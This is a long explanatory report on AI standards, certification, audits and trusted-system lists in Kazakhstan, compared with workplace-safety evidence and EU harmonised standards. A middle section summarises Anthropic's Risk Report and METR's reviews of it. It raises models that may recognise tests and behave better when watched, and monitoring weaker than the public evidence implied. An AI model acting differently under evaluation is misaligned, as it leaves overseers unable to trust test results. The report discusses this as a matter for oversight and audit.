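A company can be certified only against a standard that sets requirements. SIST's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 defines conformity as fulfilling a requirement and nonconformity as failing to fulfil one. ISO/IEC 5339 only recommends that an AI producer ask questions, including what could go wrong. If the Astana company behind the clinic's chatbot gave a poor answer to that question, or none, an auditor could not record a nonconformity, because the standard doesn't require an answer.

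The Committee or a private body could solve this by writing a certification scheme based on the guidance. The scheme might require a developer to answer every producer question in writing, name the person responsible and update the answers each year. An auditor could check all of that. The certificate would show compliance with the scheme, so its value would depend on how strict the scheme was. ISO/IEC 24668 is closer to being usable because it has a rating model, but someone would still have to choose the minimum rating.

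The company next needs a certification body, an independent organisation that audits it and decides whether to issue the certificate. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. An accreditation body, which in Kazakhstan is the National Center of Accreditation, checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds rules for those that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.

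Recognition of a certificate abroad depends largely on agreements in which accreditation bodies assess one another and accept one another's work. These agreements cover particular kinds of certification, so recognition for quality management does not automatically extend to AI. A Kazakh exporter should ask its customers which accreditation they accept before it pays for an audit.

Kazakh organisations already use this system for other subjects. Government for Citizens, the state corporation that runs public service centres, holds a certificate to ST RK ISO 9001-2016, the national edition of the quality management standard. A certification body in Astana issued the certificate in November 2025, and it is listed in the state register. A foreign body, CERT International, certified the anti-bribery system of the Export Credit Agency of Kazakhstan to both ISO 37001 and the Kazakh edition, ST RK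 ISO 37001-2017. A company can therefore be certified to an ST RK standard if the standard contains requirements.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has not been confirmed as one of the seven national standards, and the announced subjects do not include a management system. Even if it is not among them, a Kazakh company could still seek a certificate, because a certification body can audit against the international text. ISO (2023) sells that text for 225 Swiss francs but has no Russian version. If there were a national edition, companies would not need an official translation.

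The European standards organisations approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026, and the national bodies of 34 countries had until September to adopt it. The standard applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. Each must run an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes it uses to direct its work with AI.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine the purpose of its AI systems, its role and whose needs it will address, and to document the limits of the management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The policy must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", which for a Kazakh company would include the AI Law.

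Under Clause 6, on planning, the organisation must set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assess and treat its risks. It must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on individuals, groups and society. For the bank with the loan-scoring model, this assessment should identify the harm to rural applicants.

Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and perform the risk and impact assessments. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving. Other management standards, such as those for quality and information security, have the same clause structure, so a company already certified to one of them can reuse part of the work.

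The seven standards could help with some of this. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its basic terms from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 and refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on risk. If Kazakhstan has adopted both, a company that follows them will have prepared for much of clause 6, though an auditor would still judge it against ISO/IEC 42001.

Annex A adds 38 controls, or measures for managing risks, in nine groups. The table gives examples of how the Astana company might apply them to the chatbot.

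| Group of controls | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| AI policies | A written policy that the managers review each year |
| Internal organisation | A named person to whom staff can report concerns |
| Resources | A list of the data, tools, computers and people that the chatbot depends on |
| Impact assessment | A study of what happens to a patient who gets a wrong answer |
| AI system life cycle | Written requirements, test results, a release plan and logs |
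| Data | Records of where the training messages came from and how staff cleaned them |
| Information for interested parties | Instructions for the clinic and a plan for reporting incidents |
| Use of AI systems | A rule that the chatbot must not diagnose patients |
| Suppliers and customers | A contract that divides duties among the model company, the Astana company and the clinic |

The controls on suppliers give an auditor a reason to ask how the Astana company chose its supplier and what it would do if the model changed. The Astana company still has no power over the foreign company that supplies the model.

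A company does not have to apply every control, and it can add its own. It must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding each control. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards, so a careful buyer will ask to see the statement as well as the certificate.

### From the first audit to renewal

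The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. They look at the scope, the policy, the method for assessing risk and the results of internal audits. A company whose risk assessment is still a blank template would normally have to finish it before stage 2.

Stage 2 tests whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick the chatbot, ask for its impact assessment and check that it was completed before the launch. The auditor might then ask a developer how the team handled the last wrong answer about chest pain, and compare the reply with the incident log. If the auditors find a serious nonconformity, the company must correct it before it can receive a certificate. For a minor one, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. People at the certification body who did not take part in the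 audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Existing Kazakh certificates follow this pattern. Government for Citizens holds one valid from 12 November 2025 to 12 November 2028. The state pension fund's quality management certificate is valid only if the fund passes yearly surveillance audits, and the Kazakhstan Housing Company has announced that it passed the first such audit of its anti-bribery system.

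The foreign company could replace the model behind the chatbot several times in the year between visits, and each time the Astana company would have to catch any new faults through its own monitoring. The auditors can check whether it did at their next visit, but by then patients may have been using a worse chatbot for months.

### What a certificate shows about a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows very little directly about a company's individual AI systems. ISO describes the standard as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". When Yandex became the first Russian company to obtain the certificate, www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025) explained that the standard assesses the management system, not the technology.

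If the bank sought certification for the unit that runs its loan model, the auditors would check that the bank had risk criteria, had applied them and had acted on the results. They would not normally run the model on new applications to see how it treats rural customers. The bank could therefore get its certificate with an unfair model if it had followed a sound process but missed the problem.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certified organisation can also be part of a larger one, so the bank could get certification for the department that makes its customer-service chatbot and leave out loan scoring. An advertisement calling the whole bank certified would then be misleading. A buyer or journalist can catch this by reading the scope on the certificate.

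The certificate still has some value, because an outsider has at least seen that the company knows which AI systems it runs, who answers for them and what happens after a complaint. Many companies could not show this. A buyer who wants evidence about the product has to ask for something else. Aidar Kurmashev of the Kazakhstan Institute for Strategic Studies, the expert quoted in *Ak Zhaiyk*, thinks a customer should know which tests an AI system has passed, where it stops being reliable and who must respond when it fails. He also thinks an international audit is not enough, because a system has to work with the language, data and uses it will encounter in Kazakhstan. The clinic's nurses would supply that kind of evidence with their test messages in mixed Kazakh and Russian.

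### Certified companies and local auditors

KPMG (2025) announced in December 2025 that its international entity had obtained the certificate, as member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had. KPMG did not mention its firm in Kazakhstan. Yandex had its certificate by July 2025 and used TÜV Austria as its auditor.

As of December 2026, no Kazakh organization is confirmed to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though one may, since companies do not have to announce their certificates. It is also unconfirmed whether the National Center of Accreditation has accredited any local body to audit AI management systems. A company that does not want to wait could hire a foreign body, as the Export Credit Agency did for its anti-bribery certificate, but should check that the body's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

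### The planned AI Standards Hub

The government wants to build some of this capacity at home. When it announced the seven standards, it said work was under way on a testing and reference centre for AI. The centre is to include an AI Standards Hub, described as "a laboratory, certification, and testing center". Whether it has opened is unconfirmed. Britain has an unrelated organisation also called the AI Standards Hub.

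The laboratory could be the most useful part because it could examine a model directly. For example, it might send the clinic's chatbot a thousand patients' messages and count how many emergencies the chatbot referred to a nurse. The laboratory would also need an agreed test method and a minimum score to decide whether the chatbot passed.

The announced partners are ISO; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications; and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has published principles for AI. They could help with methods and training, but none of them accredits certification bodies. The Hub would still need accreditation, like any other certification body or laboratory, for its certificates to count abroad.

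The Hub would also need to be independent. If National Information Technologies JSC, which helped draft the standards, also ran the Hub, it could end up certifying AI systems it had built. The announcement does not name an operator, so the government can still choose an independent one.

### The lists of trusted systems

Article 19 of the AI Law sets up a separate route for individual systems rather than organisations. Sector agencies compile lists of trusted high-risk AI systems and publish them on their websites. The lists are meant to ensure trust and spread good practice within each sector. Software that balances the national power grid could be listed, but the clinic's booking chatbot probably could not, because it is a medium-risk system.

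The ministry responsible for AI has set the procedure. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* and CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems* both summarise it, and their accounts agree:

1. The owner commissions an audit and obtains a positive conclusion.
2. The owner applies to the sector agency, attaching the conclusion and documents that prove its intellectual property rights.
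3. The agency has ten working days to review the system's purpose, its functions and the documents.
4. If everything is in order, the agency adds the system to the list and publishes the entry within five working days.
5. If something is wrong, the agency notifies the owner, who can correct the documents and resubmit them for a faster review.

A successful application should therefore take about three weeks once the audit is finished. The agency can read a file in ten working days but would hardly have time to test grid software, so it will depend heavily on the auditor's conclusion.

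A company that builds on someone else's model could have trouble providing the ownership documents. The Astana company can prove that it owns its code, but it rents the language model that its product runs on. If it made a high-risk product this way, it would need to know whether a licence from the model's maker is enough, and neither summary covers this case.

### Who audits, and against what

EY writes that private auditors carry out the work under the rules for auditing information systems, which a minister approved in Order No. 263 of 13 June 2018. Legal 500, a law firm directory, also refers to qualified persons or entities working under those rules.

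Article 20 of the AI Law adds two checks to an ordinary information system audit. The auditor must assess the quality of the data libraries used to train the model and whether they were used lawfully, and must check the system for prohibited capabilities, such as covert emotion detection. The article cites none of the seven standards. The 2018 order is older than all of them, so it could refer to them only through a later amendment. An owner who followed ISO/IEC 23894 would have useful risk records to show the auditor, but those records would not entitle the owner to a positive conclusion.

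Training data may be the hardest part of such an audit when the model comes from a company abroad. The auditor would probably have to rely on that company's published statements, limit the conclusion to data that the Kazakh owner added, or refuse to give a positive conclusion. The audit would be much easier if the owner had trained the model from scratch.

Owners should also check which audit rules now apply. Заң және Құқық's *Article 7. Competence of the authorized body of the Law On Informatization* shows that a law of 9 January 2026 removed the article listing the responsible ministry's powers in this field, which puts the status of the 2018 order in doubt. According to a note in the Republic of Kazakhstan's Russian text of the AI Law, the law of 24 June 2026 also changes the first paragraph of Article 20, which refers to the audit rules. Like that law's other amendments, this one may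 only update the terminology, but it could also alter who may carry out audits or how.

### Is the audit compulsory?

Article 19 requires an audit only for owners and holders "applying for inclusion" in a list, according to the Republic of Kazakhstan's English text. EY reads it the same way. Digital Watch's article also says that the audit comes before inclusion in a list, though its headline gives a different impression. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, carries a broader reading that high-risk systems in general are subject to audits and monitored lists, but the wording of Article 19 does not support it.

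There may be an exception for critical infrastructure. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that an audit is mandatory for high-risk systems that the state classifies as critical information and communications infrastructure, and that these systems must also pass tests against information security requirements. Articles 19 and 20 contain no such rule. It probably comes from the information security rule in Article 17, which brings in duties from other legislation. The owner of the grid software should assume that it needs an audit until a lawyer confirms otherwise, even if it doesn't want to be on the trusted list.

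For everyone else, the incentive to apply is mainly reputation. The fines EY reports are small, and none is for skipping the audit. An owner can be fined for failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system if harm results, or for not telling users about synthetic content that may mislead them. A large enterprise pays about $850 for a first offence and $1,700 for another within a year, which is probably less than the price of a serious audit. A sector agency could strengthen the incentive by buying only listed systems, though Article 19 does not require this.

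No system has yet been confirmed to be on a trusted list. Each agency publishes its own list, so a buyer of medical AI would have to check the health ministry's website, and a buyer of grid software would have to check the energy ministry's.

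## Do standards of this kind make AI safer or open markets?

The trade ministry presented the seven standards as a way to encourage more responsible use of AI and earn Kazakh companies more trust abroad. It is unconfirmed whether any study has measured the effect of an AI standard on actual harm, so the evidence on safety comes from older management standards, mainly for workplace safety, and it is mixed. Greater trust abroad is more plausible among customers who already work with ISO standards than in the European Union (EU), which is writing separate standards to support its AI rules.

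### Evidence from workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is a useful comparison because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain processes and allowed certification but set no maximum number of accidents. Accidents are also easier to count than unfair loan scores because employers have to report many of them.

Researchers still have to work out whether certification makes firms safer or firms that are already safer tend to get certified. If certified factories average six injuries a year and other factories average nine, certification may have lowered the average by three, or the certified factories may have had fewer injuries before they applied.

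Figures from before certification help to separate the two explanations. If injuries fell from eight to six at the certified factories and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect is (6 − 8) − (9 − 10) = −1, or one injury prevented a year, not three. This method, called difference-in-differences, can still mislead if, for example, a new director replaces dangerous machines and applies for a certificate in the same year. The estimate would then include injuries prevented by the new machines.

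In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) compared certified workplaces in the United States with others that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate. They used certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies, and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. They also found a selection effect, since the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer cases than comparable ones.

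The results from Denmark are less encouraging. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, used national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. Two years before certification, the workplaces that went on to be certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, the difference was 15%, practically the same given the uncertainty in both estimates. The researchers also found no reduction in the total number of reportable accidents.

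Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early difference. Safer workplaces may have chosen to certify, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard did some good before certification. The American and Danish results may also differ because severe accidents are rarer than injuries in general, so a modest improvement is harder to detect.

In both countries, certified workplaces were safer than average. That is useful to a buyer choosing a supplier, whether or not certification caused the difference. But the pattern may not hold everywhere. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was more common in industries with worse accident rates and was only loosely related to the number of accidents.

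### From accidents to AI

The studies covered a standard that sets requirements and is checked by outside auditors, while most of the standards likely to be among Kazakhstan's seven contain only guidance. A company can follow the easy parts of such guidance and skip the expensive ones without any auditor noticing, so these results are not a reason to expect a 20% reduction in AI failures.

AI failures can also remain hidden for longer. When a worker is injured, both the worker and the employer know about it, but a rural applicant whom the bank's loan-scoring model wrongly rejects may never find out that the model was at fault. Management standards depend on organisations learning from their failures, so they will probably work less well where few people report them.

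It is still early to do a study like the Danish one on AI standards. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so a company certified in mid-2024 will not reach the three-year mark until mid-2027. Counting certificates or asking managers whether a standard has helped would be quicker, but neither would show whether fewer people were harmed.

Kazakhstan could prepare for a better study now. Several banks could give small test loans to some of the applicants their models reject, and record how often the models turn down people who would have repaid. If some banks then adopted ISO/IEC 23894 a year before the others, researchers could compare the changes in both groups. The banks would have to start recording before they adopted the standard, because nobody can reconstruct those error rates afterwards.

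### What a review of documents can establish

A recent review of a leading AI company illustrates the limits of checking a company's own account of its safeguards. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from the company's AI, including the threat of misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend.

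Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

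METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions.

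They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples found only in the internal version suggested to them that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

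A careful reader of such a document can find a gap in the argument, or a conclusion that the evidence does not support, without access to the model. But the reader cannot tell from it whether the company recorded every incident, or whether the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even an accurate record of the results will be misleading.

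METR had more information for a second review, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers with such data can check a company's claims as well as its reasoning.

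Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous report. The bank in the earlier example also chooses its own risk limit, because ISO/IEC 23894 has no fixed one. An auditor who reads the bank's risk register can object to a careless score for rural applicants. To find out whether the model treats them fairly, the auditor needs access to the model and a set of past applications, and permission to test the model on them. The standard does not provide that access, so the bank should include it in the audit contract.

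### Why shared standards can make trade cheaper

Suppose the Astana software company wants to sell its booking chatbot to clinics in three countries, and each country requires a different test costing $30,000. The company would spend $90,000 before its first sale. If all three countries accepted one test and each added only a $5,000 check in the local language, the total would fall to $45,000. Small exporters gain most, because a test costs the same however many clinics a company serves.

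The standards identified so far would save much less than this, because none of them contains a test that other countries could accept. They could still shorten negotiations. A foreign clinic that knows ISO/IEC 5339 can send an AI company the standard's list of questions for AI producers, and the company can reuse most of its answers for the next customer. This works best if the national edition is identical to the international standard.

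World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage countries to share standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a binding technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards where they exist. It may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for reaching a legitimate goal, for example because of the country's climate. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows international standards and serves a goal such as health or safety is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although other members can try to prove otherwise.

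A code of good practice in the same agreement applies a similar rule to voluntary standards, and central government standards bodies must follow the code. The Committee avoided a possible dispute by adopting ISO/IEC 22989, because trading partners could have asked it to justify writing a separate Kazakh vocabulary for AI when an international one already existed.

The agreement does not require a foreign customer to buy from a company that follows an ISO standard. Under it, governments should accept test results from other countries whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. A Kazakh laboratory, including one at the planned AI Standards Hub, would have to convince them of that.

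There is a larger gap for software that customers use over the internet. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, such as a medical scanner with built-in AI, but not services, and a chatbot that a clinic rents by the month is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a smaller role, mainly as evidence in disputes over whether a country's technical standards undermine its promise to open a market. The AI Concept's export target is for AI services, so the stronger rules for goods may not apply to much of what Kazakhstan hopes to sell.

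### The European Union's own standards

The EU's AI Act can apply to a Kazakh company that sells an AI system in Europe. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include software that assesses whether people are creditworthy. If the developer of the bank's loan-scoring model sold it to a German bank, following ISO/IEC 23894 would help the developer organise the work but would not create a legal presumption that the model complied with the Act.

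Of all standards, only harmonised ones give a system that meets them a "presumption of conformity" with the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards organisations for a standard on a particular legal requirement. It checks the finished text against the act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, who have to show that a system meeting the standard does not comply with the law. A company may use another method, but it has to make the case for that method itself.

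The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit the law. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, does not fit the EU's AI Act because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the act requires. One likely difference is whom the system protects. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks in relation to its own objectives, although it must also study the effects on other people. The act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not the company aims to avoid it.

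The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, including governance, documentation and control over the life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it especially to Article 17 of the EU act, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European standards organisations adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it.

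EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the act as of 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's request also covers risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A company that follows EN 18286 is not presumed to comply with the act on those subjects. Risk management does have a draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to national bodies for comment in May.

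The table shows the status of the main documents in October 2026. A European edition of an ISO/IEC text carries the prefix EN, but that does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

| Document | Subject | Presumption of conformity with the EU act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5339 | Questions about AI applications | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and its European edition | Advice on managing AI risk | No |
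| ISO/IEC 42001 and its European edition | AI management systems | No |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for AI providers | Yes, for the matching requirements |
| prEN 18228 | AI risk management | No, still a draft |

The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which the European Parliament notes was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The developer of the loan model has about a year to prepare for the first date and still lacks most of the standards it would want to use.

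By October, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for large general-purpose models. It refers the makers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Outsiders may also find it hard to follow the drafting. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations do this work. Kazakhstan does not vote on European standards, so its exporters depend on published drafts to learn what future standards will require.

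ISO/IEC standards are still a reasonable starting point for that exporter. It can reuse its list of systems, test records and named responsibilities when it turns to EN 18286. It should then compare its procedures with the EU act clause by clause, and should not advertise an ISO certificate as proof of compliance in Europe. Customers in countries without such a law may be satisfied with the certificate.

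### Who would do the work

A standard has little effect if few people know how to apply it. Banks are probably among the better-prepared users in Kazakhstan. Huseyin Atakan Varol, a dean at Nazarbayev University in Astana, calls the country one of the most progressive in the world for AI in financial technology. Satubaldina quotes him in *Why Kazakhstan's AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026).

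Even in finance, most organisations are at an early stage with AI. In a survey of 232 financial organisations in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, published by the National Bank of Kazakhstan in February 2026, 36% already used AI and 56% were considering it within a year. On progress, 38% were still doing research, 28% had pilots or partial use, and only 2%, or about five organisations, had introduced AI at full scale.

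Partial and full use add up to 30%, but 36% say they use AI, probably because the answers come from separate questions. The National Bank combines the totals for all three countries, so Kazakhstan's own share could be higher or lower.

The standards could be well timed, because a bank that is still planning its first model can set risk criteria before it has spent much money. A bank with a finished model will be tempted to choose criteria that the model already meets. But banks need employees who can set sensible criteria, and the National Bank concludes from a comparison of international rankings that technological maturity and human capital remain Central Asia's main long-term challenges in adopting AI.

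Satubaldina describes a similar weakness outside finance. Kazakhstan ranks 10th for online government services but 115th for cooperation between universities and industry. It spends less than 1% of its economic output on research and development, and Varol says nearly all of that comes from the state. This matters for standards because testing methods often come from universities, while the systems to test are in companies. If universities and companies rarely work together, Kazakhstan will find it harder to train people who can examine a real product.

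Birbayeva reports in *Can Kazakhstan's AI Strategy Deliver Both Growth and Smarter Governance?* (2026) that the government wants at least 80% of school, college and university graduates to have basic AI skills by 2029. It also plans advanced courses for students and further training for teachers. Basic skills would help a clinic's receptionist notice a chatbot's mistake. Auditing a loan model takes much more, including statistics, knowledge of lending and enough confidence to tell a bank that its test is inadequate. The advanced courses will therefore matter more for the standards than the 80% target.

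### National expertise or foreign rules?

In October 2026, Aidar Kurmashev of the Kazakhstan Institute for Strategic Studies argued that the country needs its own experts in AI safety. *Ak Zhaiyk* published his comments after President Tokayev proposed studying an American agreement on superintelligence as a possible model for other countries. As Kurmashev describes it, the agreement has four layers of control. A company monitors its AI systems, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an independent auditor examines both, and a board committee oversees the whole process. The agreement is voluntary and carries no legal penalties.

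Kurmashev's main concern is that developers know how they trained a model, which tests it went through and what limitations they found, while government agencies usually do not. Kazakhstan is using more AI in public administration, so officials increasingly have to judge these products. He thinks national expertise becomes more important as AI plays a larger part in decisions that affect citizens' rights.

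He does not oppose international rules. Comparable requirements would help Kazakh buyers compare suppliers, and he wants Kazakh specialists to have a say in the rules.

The opposing case is that a country of about 20 million people gains more by adopting rules that others have written. Drafting and updating its own standards takes specialists whom Kazakhstan needs elsewhere. Foreign model makers may also decide not to serve a small market with unusual requirements, which would leave the Almaty clinic with fewer chatbots to choose from. Kazakh exporters would have to follow their customers' rules anyway, so separate national standards would make them do part of the work twice.

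This argument is strong for definitions and general procedures. A Kazakh definition of "training data" would not protect people any better than ISO's. The argument is weaker where the foreign rules conflict or are unfinished, as most of the EU's standards are. Someone in Kazakhstan has to decide whether to follow European law, the voluntary American agreement or neither, and that decision takes expertise.

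Foreign rules also cannot provide evidence about local use, such as how well a chatbot handles patients who mix Kazakh and Russian, and few organisations abroad have a reason to collect it. Kazakhstan could adopt the international texts with as few changes as possible and have its specialists work on test messages, audits and the questions that buyers ask suppliers. A few could also sit on ISO committees and report faults that the existing guidance misses.
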